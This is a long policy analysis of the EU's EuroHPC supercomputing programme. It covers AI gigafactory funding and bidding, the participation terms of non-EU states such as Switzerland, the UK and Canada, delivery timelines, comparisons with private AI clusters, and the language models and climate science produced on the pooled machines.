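| Minimum size in the second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

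A newer chip counts as more than one H100, so a site can qualify with far fewer physical chips than these numbers of H100s. In both phases, the EU's contribution is also capped at 17% of the equipment cost. For a large site, the first-phase amount of €200 million is 17% of about €1.2 billion, so the EU's share will be below 17% if the first 40,000 H100-equivalents cost more than that.

The EU contributions add up to €5 billion, and matching national money would bring the public total to €10 billion. Private investors should provide another €20 billion, according to DW (2026). But only the first phase has firm EU funding, of €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC and on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which the member states and the Parliament are still negotiating.

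Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, criticises the small commitment and the continued reliance on American chips. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) also contrasts the €30 billion headline figure with the €1 billion that the EU has committed. If national governments match that sum, firm public funding would be €2 billion, one fifteenth of the headline figure.

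The criticism is fair, though the EU cannot legally commit money from a budget that does not exist yet. The uncertainty matters most to bidders, who must submit a binding plan for reaching full size while the public contribution to the expansion is only an estimate. They have some protection, because their 12 months to complete the expansion start only when the additional money is available.

The call also specifies what kind of computing the public buys. At a large site, 60% of the computing time in the first contract is for a managed platform where developers can train and adapt models, and 40% is for ready-made services, such as access to models the site already hosts. At a medium site, the split is 50/50. Ready-made services are useful for a public authority with no AI specialists, but they leave less time for training new models.

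### Pledges, bidders and deadlines

Companies showed strong interest when they did not have to commit. The European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported non-binding proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states.

Several groups have since presented themselves as bidders. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network supplier Nokia and the telecoms company Telia joined with Verda, Nscale and Skeleton in November 2026. All six EU countries in the Nordic-Baltic region have signed the joint procurement agreement, so this group could draw on several governments. The French cloud company Scaleway has formed a consortium called AION, according to BeBeez.

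Portugal is bidding for a site at Sines, a port with undersea cables and a good power supply. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that the country has set aside up to €200 million for computing time, the amount a large site needs in the first phase. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce says German investors are interested but worry about bureaucracy.

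The Portuguese bid also shows how hard it is to separate a government's roles. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* tell governments not to discuss future bids with particular consortia, so that all bidders compete on equal terms. Yet Banco Português de Fomento, a state-owned development bank, is steering the Sines bid, and the government is a future customer of the site. This may be within the rules, but rival bidders in Portugal would have reason to ask how the government separates its roles as customer and bank owner.

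EuroHPC originally set a bid deadline of 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported an extension to 3 December after no bids had arrived. The lack of bids is weak evidence about demand, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids just before a deadline.

In a second extension, on 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. This was to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and submit their commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Under the regulation, governments should have made these commitments before the call opened. Some were evidently not ready three months later, although a medium site requires only €100 million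 of national money in the first phase.

The deadline for large sites remained 3 December. EuroHPC must now evaluate the bids. Its Governing Board will then rank the consortia and offer contracts in that order until the money runs out. A winner has up to 18 months from signing to open the first phase. If it signs in July 2027, for example, the site might not open until January 2029, almost four years after von der Leyen's announcement.

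### Is private capital the only route?

The main argument for private consortia is that EuroHPC could not afford seven sites on its usual terms. If each site cost €4 billion, paying half would take €14 billion from the EU budget, more than three times the current limit on EU funding for everything EuroHPC does.

The model also moves a good deal of risk away from governments. Germany covers any JUPITER costs above the agreed budget, whereas a gigafactory's consortium bears the losses from overruns and delays. The public pays nothing until it can use the site. Commercial operators may also be better at running the cloud services that start-ups want, which most EuroHPC centres were not built to provide.

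But the consortium needs other customers for most of its capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers large enough to make a site profitable will probably include the American cloud companies that Europe is trying to depend on less. EuroHPC JU accepts this in the first phase and asks bidders to plan how to attract more European users over time. Bidders should also have European-controlled software running within four years of opening. The first public contract lasts only five years from opening, so the EU could spend most of that period paying for time on a site that depends on foreign software and customers.

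Open Future also questions whether European companies and researchers will need computing on this scale. This objection is less serious for taxpayers, because private investors would lose most of the money if customers stayed away. But governments would be tied to prices agreed at the start, and computing usually gets cheaper. If the market price halved after two years, they could be paying twice as much as other customers.

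The public side also has little control over when it gets its computing time. For exceptionally large jobs, such as training a foundation model, EuroHPC JU asks the consortium to provide a single block of capacity "on a best-efforts basis", by mutual agreement. An EU project that needed most of a site for three months would have to negotiate with an operator that has paying customers on the same machines. This is a serious weakness, because gigafactories were originally meant for training very large models.

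Buying computing time may be expensive too. In the first phase of a large site, the EU and the states would spend €400 million. At €2 per GPU-hour, that would buy the equivalent of about 4,600 H100s running continuously for five years, or 11% of the minimum capacity. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents and a budget of €500 million for an expected six years. If JUPITER ran continuously, it would cost about €0.40 per GPU-hour.

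The comparison favours JUPITER because its budget leaves out some things a new commercial site would need, such as a building and a very large power connection. No machine runs without interruption, and the gigafactory price includes more software and support. Even so, a fivefold difference leaves room for these costs. At JUPITER's price relative to size, a machine three to four times as large would cost €1.5–2 billion, no more than the public money planned for the first phase of all seven gigafactories.

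Private capital is therefore necessary for seven sites, but perhaps not for one. With a single public machine, governments could decide who uses it and when, and could give all of it to one project. The obstacle may be where governments are willing to spend money, more than the total amount. Their pledges are for sites in their own countries, and when Finland offered its neighbours a share of LUMI-AI, five of them contributed a total of €56 million.

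## How countries outside the EU take part

Twelve of EuroHPC's 39 Participating States are outside the EU. They range from Norway, a founding member with a stake in two machines, to Canada, which joined on 30 October 2026. None of them can host a EuroHPC supercomputer, quantum computer or AI gigafactory, because the law reserves all sites for EU member states. They can otherwise take part to very different degrees.

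### Degrees of participation

The table starts with the closest form of involvement. The Council of the EU set out the first five forms in 2021, and the last consists of separate agreements and projects.

| Form | What the country pays | What it gets | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in a hosting consortium | Part of the cost of one machine | A national share of the computing time and votes on that machine | Host the machine |
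| Membership | A fee for joining an EU programme, plus contributions to EuroHPC | A seat on the Governing Board, research grants, the right to join a consortium | Vote on where machines go |
| Observer status | The programme fee | Board papers and a place in the discussions | Vote |
| Association only | The programme fee | Its researchers can compete for the Union share | Count on any computing time |
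| Case-by-case access | No fixed price | Time for particular users, if the board finds that this serves the EU's interests | Count on a second award |
| Research cooperation | Usually its own researchers' costs | Joint projects | Claim computing time |

The first four forms all depend on association. Only Participating States can form a hosting consortium, and a new non-EU member must first join Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. The fee for these programmes covers far more than computing. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland budgets CHF666m to rejoin EU research programmes*, Switzerland's return cost an initial 666 million Swiss francs, whereas it had promised at most €10 million for its 5% of LUMI. A government cannot buy a share of a supercomputer separately, so EuroHPC is a poor fit for countries with little interest in the rest of EU research.

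A country applying for membership must accept EuroHPC's Statutes in writing and explain how its national supercomputing strategy fits EuroHPC's aims. Since January 2026, it has been able to present a quantum strategy instead. It must also contribute money or resources, but the regulation sets no minimum.

### Norway, Iceland and Türkiye

Norway and Iceland have the most secure position of any countries outside the EU. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to a few neighbouring countries. The Council of the EU listed them as members alongside the EU states, without conditions. Like EU countries, they pay through the EU's contribution to EuroHPC, which includes money from EEA countries, and they also paid directly for LUMI.

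According to Sigma2, LUMI had about 80 times the capacity of Norway's largest machine at the time. Norway's share of roughly 2% therefore equalled the capacity of about 1.6 such machines.

EEA membership also makes it easier to apply for research funding. The EU restricts some calls for proposals in areas it considers strategic, such as AI and quantum technology. *Horizon package 2021–2027*, a guide from Switzerland's state secretariat for research (SERI), explains that associated countries must pass an EU validation process before their researchers can apply, but that EEA countries are exempt.

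Türkiye has no such exemption. Its membership, like those of Switzerland, Montenegro and North Macedonia, lasts only while it is associated with at least one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC. It still has a guaranteed share of MareNostrum 5, a large supercomputer, because it helps pay for the machine and its AI upgrade. But if a dispute with the EU ended Türkiye's association, it would lose its seat on the board even if it had paid everything it owed.

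### How Switzerland lost its seat but kept its computing time

Switzerland joined EuroHPC in 2019 and helped to buy LUMI (Bamert, 2025, *Digital Europe Programme now open to Switzerland*). Its association with EU research expired with Horizon 2020 at the end of 2020. In 2021 the Swiss government abandoned seven years of talks on a general agreement about its relations with the EU, and that July the EU downgraded Switzerland to non-associated status, according to Swissinfo. Switzerland could no longer be a member of EuroHPC, although the dispute had nothing to do with supercomputers.

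LUMI started operating in 2022, while Switzerland was outside. Swiss researchers could use it all the same, for two reasons:

- Switzerland's 5% came from its agreement with the other LUMI countries, which remained in force.
- Its past association with Horizon 2020 still gave them access to the Union share of the first EuroHPC machines, and a later dispute could not change this.

By November 2024, Swiss project leaders had won eight large awards from the EU's share of computing time. The Council of the EU also let former members keep their votes on machines they had helped to buy under the 2018 regulation. Switzerland therefore kept the computing time it had already paid for and its vote on how the machine was run.

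The lapse did more harm in other ways. Switzerland had to pay its own researchers to take part in EU projects, and it had no general vote while EuroHPC planned the AI Factories. It was also absent when the LUMI-AI consortium formed, although the host could now invite it to join, with the Commission's consent. So most of the damage from a political dispute may appear only with the next generation of machines.

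A country in the same position today would have less protection, because the clause on former members' votes covers only machines bought under the 2018 regulation. If Canada paid for part of a new machine and then lost its association, it would presumably have to rely on its contract with the other funders for both its computing time and any influence over the machine.

### The Swiss return

Switzerland regained access in stages. A transitional arrangement opened most EU calls for 2025, including EuroHPC's, to Swiss applicants before the two sides had signed an association agreement. SERI's *Swiss participation in the Horizon package 2021–2027* (2025) warned that if the agreement was not in place when the EU signed a grant, the Swiss partner would get its money from the Swiss government instead of the EU and would have to give up any role as coordinator. In that case, a project with partners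 from only three countries, one of them Switzerland, would most probably get no funding, so SERI advised applicants to include at least three EU or associated countries besides Switzerland.

Switzerland and the EU signed their agreement on 10 November 2025, with effect from the start of that year, according to SERI's *Status update* (2025). Switzerland rejoined EuroHPC the same month. In October, it had already won an AI Factory Antenna called HEARTS, which focuses on meteorology (GGBA's *Switzerland joins European AI Factory network with new “HEARTS” antenna* (2025)). In December, its researchers gained full access to Horizon Europe's strategic calls for 2026 and 2027. Digital Europe's calls on cybersecurity and semiconductors remain closed to them because the EU reserves these for its members and EEA countries, according to the University of Fribourg (2025).

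### The United Kingdom's partial membership

The UK also lost access because of politics. It spent three years outside EU research programmes after Brexit. The trade agreement of December 2020 provided for its association with Horizon Europe, but the EU held this back during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. Association took effect with the 2024 work programmes, according to EEAS's *UK joins Horizon Europe and Copernicus programmes*. The UK had no stake in LUMI, Leonardo or MareNostrum 5, so it had no paid-for computing time to fall back on.

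It joined EuroHPC on 13 May 2024. Its researchers could already use the machines through association, so the main gain from membership was the right to compete for EuroHPC's research grants. The UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* (2024) sets out the terms:

- Membership covers only the part of EuroHPC that Horizon Europe funds, worth about £770 million from 2021 to 2027.
- British applicants cannot receive grants from Digital Europe or the Connecting Europe Facility, because the UK does not pay into those programmes.
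- The UK government must match EuroHPC's grants to British participants, case by case.
- If EuroHPC restricts a Horizon-funded call to EU member states, the EU reimburses the UK.

The £770 million is less generous than it sounds, because it is the whole budget for all participating countries over seven years, more than three of which had already passed. British groups also have to compete for any of it.

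The terms for computing time are much better. Association with Horizon Europe is enough to qualify, so British researchers can get free time on machines bought largely with Digital Europe money, although the UK contributes nothing to that programme. The UK does bring in some money through Horizon Europe, and the other Participating States do not have to match it unless they agree to.

The refund is also sensible because it lets the EU keep sensitive projects to itself without charging outsiders for grants they cannot compete for. But it covers only grants and gives the UK no right to computing time.

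The UK has since moved closer to the AI Factories. In *Fresh UK-EU collaboration on AI to unlock new avenues for innovation* (2025), its government offered up to £2.5 million for an Antenna, a sum the EU would match. This is far less than the £1.5 billion the UK was planning to spend on computing facilities at home. The UK uses EuroHPC mainly to gain research partners and extra computing time, so another political break would harm it less than it would harm Iceland, which has no comparable programme.

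### Canada, and who might be next

Albania and Moldova became the 36th and 37th Participating States in 2025. Canada is a much larger addition and the first member in the Americas. It joined at an EU–Canada summit in Montréal, two years after it became associated with Horizon Europe, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). In the announcement, EuroHPC JU promises Canada access to European supercomputers, AI machines and quantum computers, as well as joint research projects.

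Canada's access rights vary by machine. Its researchers qualify for the Union share of JUPITER and other newer machines through Horizon Europe. But the first eight machines require association with Horizon 2020, and Canada was not associated with that programme. Taken literally, the rule means that Canadians need a special decision by the Governing Board to use LUMI or Leonardo even though Canada is now a member, but that decision should be a formality.

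Canada's entry gives it access to machines in Europe that no American company owns, but those machines still depend on American chips. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) is therefore only partly right to present the entry as a way to depend less on Washington.

South Korea, New Zealand and Japan could join EuroHPC in the same way. The European Commission's *List of participating countries (HE)* (2026) shows South Korea and New Zealand as associated with the part of Horizon Europe on global challenges and industry. Their terms expressly include "institutionalised European partnerships", the category EuroHPC belongs to, so both appear to meet the basic condition for applying. Japan's association followed in July 2026 (EUbusiness' *Japan officially joins EU's Horizon Europe research programme* (2026)). Neither Japan nor South Korea had joined EuroHPC when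 Canada did.

Japan already has a looser link to EuroHPC. EuroHPC JU reports that RIKEN, the research institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, signed a letter of intent with it in 2025. The Council of the EU wanted access arrangements with foreign partners to be based mainly on reciprocity, and RIKEN could offer time on Fugaku in return. Most countries without a major supercomputer have nothing similar to offer.

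In September 2026 EuroHPC launched a supercomputing network for AI with Latin America and the Caribbean, described in EuroHPC JU's *Europe and Latin America strengthen digital ties with High-Performance Computing and AI* (2026). The network is part of Global Gateway, the EU's programme for investing in infrastructure abroad, so EuroHPC can choose partners for foreign policy reasons as well as research needs.

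### Foreign firms in the gigafactories

For supercomputers, the main question is which country a user works in. AI gigafactories bring in private investors, so the Council of the European Union also had to decide which foreign companies could help to build, supply and use them. The 2026 amendment treats each role differently:

| Role | Rule for companies from outside the EU |
|---|---|
| Coordinator, which signs for the consortium | Not allowed: it must have its headquarters in the EU and be under EU control |
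| Other consortium members | Open to companies established in Participating States; the call sets the limits for others |
| Suppliers chosen by tender | Same conditions as for consortium members |
| Users of the Union share | Must be in the EU or in a country associated with Horizon Europe, Digital Europe or the Connecting Europe Facility |
| Other customers from outside the EU | Same conditions as for consortium members |

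The test for who controls the coordinator comes partly from EU anti-money-laundering law. The test covers direct and indirect control, through ownership or other means. An American cloud company's Dutch subsidiary would therefore fail it, even with a head office in Amsterdam.

Under the regulation, the treatment of the other members of a consortium depends mainly on where they are established. The same Dutch subsidiary is established in a Participating State, so the general restriction on outsiders does not clearly apply to it. The call and the hosting agreement can add stricter conditions to protect the EU's security. Canadian firms also benefit from this rule because Canada became a Participating State on 30 October 2026, five weeks before bids for the large sites were due.

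The supplier rule applies to the company that wins the tender, not to every maker of parts inside the machine. A European firm such as Bull can therefore sell a system that uses AMD chips, as it is doing for LUMI-AI.

### The Cooperation Agreement

A non-member country can get better terms for its companies through an AI gigafactory Cooperation Agreement. EuroHPC and the country's government would agree on which companies under that country's control may join consortia and use the sites. Once they sign, the restrictions on consortium members from that country should "in principle" no longer apply, wording that leaves EuroHPC some room to turn down a particular company. A similar agreement with the EU has the same effect.

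Suppose a Japanese telecoms company wanted to invest in a site in Poland. Without an agreement, it could join only if the call admitted companies from Japan, and it might also have to meet extra security conditions. An agreement would normally let it join the consortium but not lead it, because the exemption does not cover the rules for coordinators. The site would still have to be in the EU.

The regulation names no candidate countries and does not require them to pay or to open their own data centres in return. It also does not specify who approves an agreement. Approval is not on the Governing Board's list of gigafactory tasks, so it may fall under the board's general powers, where all Participating States have equal votes. In that case, Norway and Canada could vote on admitting another country's companies, although they cannot vote on which consortia EuroHPC selects.

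Governments outside the EU may also be able to buy into a gigafactory. The regulation does not require all the Participating States that match the EU's contribution to be EU members. If Norway paid part of the national contribution to a site in Finland, it would get computing time in proportion to its payment and a seat on the site's public governance body. This would be the closest a country outside the EU could come to having its own gigafactory.

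## What the pooled machines have delivered

EuroHPC has given Europe much faster public supercomputers than it had before, but each has taken a long time. The four largest working machines took 41 to 54 months to go from the choice of a host to full operation. They have produced prize-winning climate science and useful AI models for European languages, though none of those models comes near the size of the leading commercial ones.

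### From selection to full operation

The table counts calendar months. Dates for the last two machines are plans.

| Machine | Host selected | Supplier chosen or contract signed | Full operation | Selection to contract | Contract to operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | June 2019 | October 2020 | January 2023 | 16 | 27 | 43 |
| Leonardo | June 2019 | September 2020 | August 2023 | 15 | 35 | 50 |
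| MareNostrum 5 | June 2019 | June 2022 | December 2023 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| JUPITER | June 2022 | October 2023 | November 2025 | 16 | 25 | 41 |
| Alice Recoque | June 2023 | November 2025 | End of 2027 | 29 | 25 | 54 |
| LUMI-AI | December 2024 | August 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 20 | 11–16 | 31–36 |

"Full operation" means something slightly different for each machine. For LUMI, it means formal acceptance on 31 January 2023, according to LUMI's *FAQ*. For Leonardo, it means the GPU section's entry into regular production on 3 August, according to Cineca's *Leonardo enters production phase*. For MareNostrum 5, it means the inauguration. JUPITER reached full capacity two months after its inauguration, according to EuroHPC JU. The end date for Alice Recoque comes from GENCI's *Alice Recoque*, and the one for LUMI-AI comes from Sigma2.

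EuroHPC was a little faster than these dates indicate, because some users started earlier. LUMI's CPU section opened in autumn 2021, and selected projects ran on Leonardo for nine months before August 2023.

Private companies can build much faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it set up a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. EuroHPC's four finished machines took four to nine times as long, even counting only from the contract. But xAI moved into an existing factory and ran gas turbines for power, which few public computing centres could do, and its figure counts from the start of building work, not the decision to build. OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas is probably more typical. Its builders broke ground in June 2024 and received the first racks of chips about a year later.

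Two public machines are fairer comparisons. The UK chose Bristol as the site of its national machine, Isambard-AI, in September 2023 and had all 5,448 of its chips running 22 months later, in July 2025. JUPITER uses the same type of chip but has more than four times as many. Barcelona's previous computer, MareNostrum 4, went out to tender in December 2016 and arrived six months later, according to The Next Platform. It was far smaller and ran mostly on ordinary processors, but the same centre bought it, without having to agree the purchase with EuroHPC.

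### Slow decisions and late suppliers

EuroHPC selected the hosts of LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 in the same month, so their timelines can be compared to estimate how long disagreement delayed MareNostrum 5. EuroHPC chose suppliers for the first two in autumn 2020. MareNostrum 5, over which Spain and the Commission disagreed, had no supplier until June 2022, some 20 months later. The site did not cause the delay, since Barcelona had almost finished the computer room and had installed transformers for 20 megawatts when EuroHPC cancelled the first tender, according to its operations director's conference remarks, reported by Data Center Dynamics.

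The final gap was much smaller. MareNostrum 5 opened only 11 months after LUMI's acceptance and four months after Leonardo, because its supplier delivered faster than theirs. When Atos won the contract, HPCwire reported that a Commission official hoped for full installation by November 2023. The machine was inaugurated in December 2023.

With LUMI, by contrast, the members decided promptly but the machine arrived late. In HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise wins 160m contract* (2020), EuroHPC's director expected it to be running by mid-2021. The date then moved to May 2022, according to SDU eScience's *LUMI full system architecture revealed*, and then to September. Tom's Hardware's *All-AMD LUMI Becomes Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputer* attributes the delay to the worldwide chip shortage. Formal acceptance came about 19 months after the original date. By then the members had nothing left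 to decide, so the supplier and its own suppliers were responsible for the delay, although promising to deliver such a machine within nine months was optimistic.

In June 2022, the EU General Court was still hearing Lenovo's challenge to the September 2020 award for Leonardo, but the case does not seem to have stopped the installation. Cineca planned full production for March 2023 but needed five more months, partly for testing and tuning.

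For the four finished machines, EuroHPC took an average of 21 months to go from choosing a host to signing a supplier, and the supplier and host took another 26 to get the machine fully working. Sharing does not account for all of the 21 months, since a single government would also have to write specifications and hold a tender. But members control this first stage, and it took longer for Alice Recoque. EuroHPC took 15 months to open that tender and 14 more to sign a contract, according to the dates in EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025). For LUMI-AI, it opened the tender after five months and took another 15 to sign a contract, according to EuroHPC JU's dates.

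Staff shortages probably contributed, as the auditors feared they would. A more favourable explanation is that an earlier contract would have meant older hardware, since both machines will use AMD's MI430X, a chip that was not on sale when EuroHPC chose the hosts. As with MareNostrum 5, though, any delay would bring newer hardware.

### JUPITER next to private clusters

Technical notes by Lockwood put JUPITER's GPU section at 5,884 nodes with four chips each, or 23,536 chips, in line with EuroHPC's rounded figure of 24,000. Lockwood compares it with Meta's clusters of 24,000 H100 chips, which date from early 2024. Meta therefore had two training clusters of about this size more than a year and a half before Europe's largest public machine reached that scale.

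The next table gives size in H100-equivalents, the unit EuroHPC uses for gigafactories. The private-sector figures come from the companies themselves, except for the Abilene conversion.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Compared with JUPITER | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1 | November 2025 |
| Meta, each of two clusters | 24,000 | 1 | 2024 |
| xAI in Memphis, first stage | 100,000 | 4 times | 2024 |
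| xAI in Memphis, expanded | 200,000 | 8 times | 2025 |
| OpenAI and Oracle in Abilene | About 1,000,000 | 42 times | Planned for 2026 |
| Large AI gigafactory at full size | 100,000 | 4 times | 2029 at the earliest |

The Abilene figure assumes that Oracle has carried out its 2025 plan to install 400,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, each worth about two and a half H100s. It could be too high if construction is late. Even the expanded Memphis cluster of 2025 is twice the minimum size for a large gigafactory, so the EU's most ambitious sites would be several years behind one company when they open.

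The November 2026 TOP500 leaves out most company clusters. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* that it also had the fewest new systems in the list's 33-year history, because AI data centres are absorbing the new hardware. JUPITER's fifth place is therefore weak evidence of where Europe stands in AI.

EuroHPC's 57,400 or so GPUs, spread over a dozen countries, add up to little more than half of one xAI cluster of 2024.

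### How long would JUPITER need to train a frontier model?

A rough answer needs four numbers:

Time = training operations ÷ (processors × peak speed × utilisation)

EuroHPC JU puts JUPITER's peak speed for AI at up to 80 exaflops, but this counts operations on 8-bit numbers and assumes that the chips can skip many multiplications by zero. Without that shortcut, which ordinary training cannot use, the peak is half as high. Using 16-bit numbers halves it again to 20 exaflops, or about 850 trillion operations a second for each chip.

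Utilisation is the part of this peak that a training run achieves, and 40% is a good result on a large machine.

The most uncertain number is the amount of training. Developers of the strongest models do not publish it. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2025 reach about 5 × 10^26 operations, so 10^27 is a reasonable guess for a frontier model of late 2026, and it may well be too low. With the whole of JUPITER, the calculation is:

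10^27 ÷ (23,536 × 8.5 × 10^14 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

The Union share is half the machine, so it would take twice as long:

| Training operations | Comparable model | Whole of JUPITER | Union share only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Threshold for "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10^26 | Between the two | 5 months | 10 months |
| 10^27 | Frontier model of late 2026 (assumed) | 4 years | 8 years |

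Training with 8-bit numbers might halve these times. Even then, training a frontier model would occupy all of JUPITER for two years of its expected six-year life, leaving no capacity for climate science or other work. With 16-bit numbers and only the Union's share of the machine, training would take longer than JUPITER is expected to last.

Training the same model would take about a month on a million H100-equivalents and 11 months on a gigafactory with 100,000. But the public would have at most 34% of that gigafactory's time, and training on that share alone would take 2.7 years. A European company could train such a model on a gigafactory if it could rent most of the site, but the time governments are buying would not be enough for them to do the same.

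Training a model with 10^25 operations would take two weeks on JUPITER, which is quite feasible. The model would be far larger than any that European teams have trained on a EuroHPC machine so far. EuroHPC's access rules are a tighter limit than JUPITER's capacity. The largest award for companies, 2.4 million GPU-hours, gives about 3 × 10^24 operations on JUPITER, less than a third of what such a model needs.

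### The AI models

These are some of the best-known language models trained on EuroHPC machines. The last column estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token, because developers count hours in different units on different machines.

| Model | Developer | Machine | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | Sapienza University of Rome | Leonardo | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1 × 10^23 |
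| Poro | Silo AI and the University of Turku | LUMI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 |
| EuroLLM | A group led from Lisbon | MareNostrum 5 | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2 × 10^23 |
| TildeOpen | Tilde, a Latvian company | LUMI | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 4 × 10^23 |
| ALIA | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | MareNostrum 5 | 40 billion | Over 6 trillion | Over 1.4 × 10^24 |

Tilde was one of four start-ups that won the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge. According to EuroHPC JU, the winners received €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, including 2 million hours for Tilde.

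All five developers released their models openly and focused on languages that American companies had served less well. Poro was built for Finnish, TildeOpen covers 34 European languages, and EuroLLM covers all 24 official languages of the EU. When the Lisbon group released the 9-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, it found the model ahead of other European open models of that size. These models are a real improvement for a Latvian or Finnish public authority that wants to run a model on its own computers. But none of their models competes in general ability with the leading commercial models, whose training probably takes hundreds of times as many operations as ALIA's.

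By the estimate above, JUPITER could train a model like ALIA in a few days, so the size of the machines is not the only thing that has held European teams back. They also need large awards of computing time, several attempts, good data and engineers, and EuroHPC mainly supplies the awards. JUPITER may change this, but it has been at full capacity for only a year. Lisbon researchers plan to use it for larger models that handle images as well as text, according to ITPro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live*.

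Cineca (2026) describes Leonardo as a major support for European and Italian AI work while JUPITER and Alice Recoque were unfinished. Cineca's *Hardware Utilization* reports that projects that study or use AI received the largest share of computing time at the Bologna centre in 2025.

### Science that needed the scale

The clearest scientific success is a simulation of the whole Earth system, run on JUPITER at a resolution of about one kilometre. It used the ICON climate model to track energy, water and carbon through the atmosphere, ocean and land. The team won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, a leading award for work on supercomputers.

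Resolution matters because a climate model divides the planet into cells and treats each one as uniform. Many global models use cells tens of kilometres wide, which are too coarse to represent a single thunderstorm, so scientists have to approximate storms with simplified formulas. Halving the width of the cells means four times as many columns of air and twice as many time steps, so the model needs eight times as much computing. Going from ten kilometres to one takes about a thousand times as much.

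The ICON team used 20,480 of JUPITER's chips, 87% of the machine, and simulated almost 146 days of climate per day of computing. At that speed, a 30-year simulation would take about 75 days. No other machine in the EU could have done this, but the team also ran the model on 8,192 chips of Alps, a supercomputer that Switzerland bought for itself. A smaller national machine was therefore enough to develop the method, and JUPITER made it run faster.

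The second example is a study of how heat drives turbulence in a fluid. The developers of Neko, a program for simulating the flow of liquids and gases, ran it on LUMI and Leonardo. Strong turbulence contains swirls of very different sizes, and a simulation that leaves out the smallest gives the wrong answer for the largest, so the group needed thousands of GPUs working on one problem. EuroHPC JU reports that the work was shortlisted for the 2023 Gordon Bell Prize, and expects programs like Neko to help with aircraft design and cleaner industrial processes. The prize rewards achievements in computing, so the shortlisting does not show that any of these benefits have arrived.

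Climate research is also among EuroHPC's priorities. Destination Earth, the EU's digital model of the planet, used 4.16 million GPU node hours between 2023 and 2025, according to Wood. At four GPUs per node, that is almost 17 million GPU-hours, about twice what the four winners of the AI challenge received together.

### What the evaluations measured

Official evaluations cover EuroHPC's money and machines far better than its results. The European Court of Auditors checked five research grant transactions in detail to test whether payments in 2024 were legal, and found an error in staff costs in one and weak time records in another. An audit of this kind can show that EuroHPC paid properly for a supercomputer, but it does not assess whether the science was worth the price or whether the machine came too late.

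The European Parliament then votes on whether each joint undertaking has managed its budget properly. Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026) uses the auditors' report as one of its starting points, so it shares much of that report's focus.

In a 2024 report on the European Commission's AI strategy, the auditors criticised missing performance indicators, a lack of checks after projects had ended and the absence of an accurate overview of EU-funded AI projects, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). They were criticising the Commission, not EuroHPC, but the AI Factories similarly started without common indicators.

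EuroHPC's totals of projects and node hours measure activity rather than results. A project that used a million node hours and produced nothing counts the same as a prize-winning project of the same size. EuroHPC could measure results better by following a sample of successful and rejected applicants for several years and comparing what they published, built or sold. It has the applications and final reports it would need.

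The Bologna centre's machines were available 95% of the time in 2025 but in use only about 73% of the time. If this average holds for Leonardo, whose GPU section has 3,456 nodes according to *LEONARDO* (2023), the gap between availability and use equals about 3,000 idle GPUs. Some idle time is unavoidable, because a scheduler must hold nodes empty until it has enough for a large job. Still, EuroHPC turns applicants away for lack of GPU time, and filling even a quarter of the gap would help as much as a new mid-sized machine.

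### What members would have bought alone

Pooling does not by itself produce more computing time per euro. The three countries behind Alice Recoque are paying half of a €354.8 million contract and will get about half of the machine. For the same money, they could have bought a machine half the size and kept all of it. Sharing lets them run a single job on twice as many chips and gives researchers in other countries access to the Union share. The larger order may also have brought a better price, but there are no other prices to compare it with.

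The rich members would certainly have bought supercomputers without EuroHPC. Alice Recoque will replace Joliot-Curie, a French national supercomputer, according to CEA, so France would have needed a successor anyway. Spain had MareNostrum 4. Germany already owned Europe's most powerful supercomputer at the start of 2022, a 44-petaflop machine at Jülich, Data Center Dynamics reported. JUPITER is more than 20 times as fast, though newer chips and a much larger budget would have improved any successor.

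Switzerland and the UK are the closest examples of wealthy countries acting alone, because both were outside EuroHPC for much of the period. Switzerland's Alps has more than 10,000 chips of the same type as JUPITER's, and the UK's Isambard-AI has about half as many. Swiss researchers used Alps to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text. By the same rule of thumb, this took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly four times the figure for ALIA. So one country with a national machine has done more in AI than any team using the pooled ones. This may be partly because Swiss institutions could give a single project thousands of chips without an international competition.

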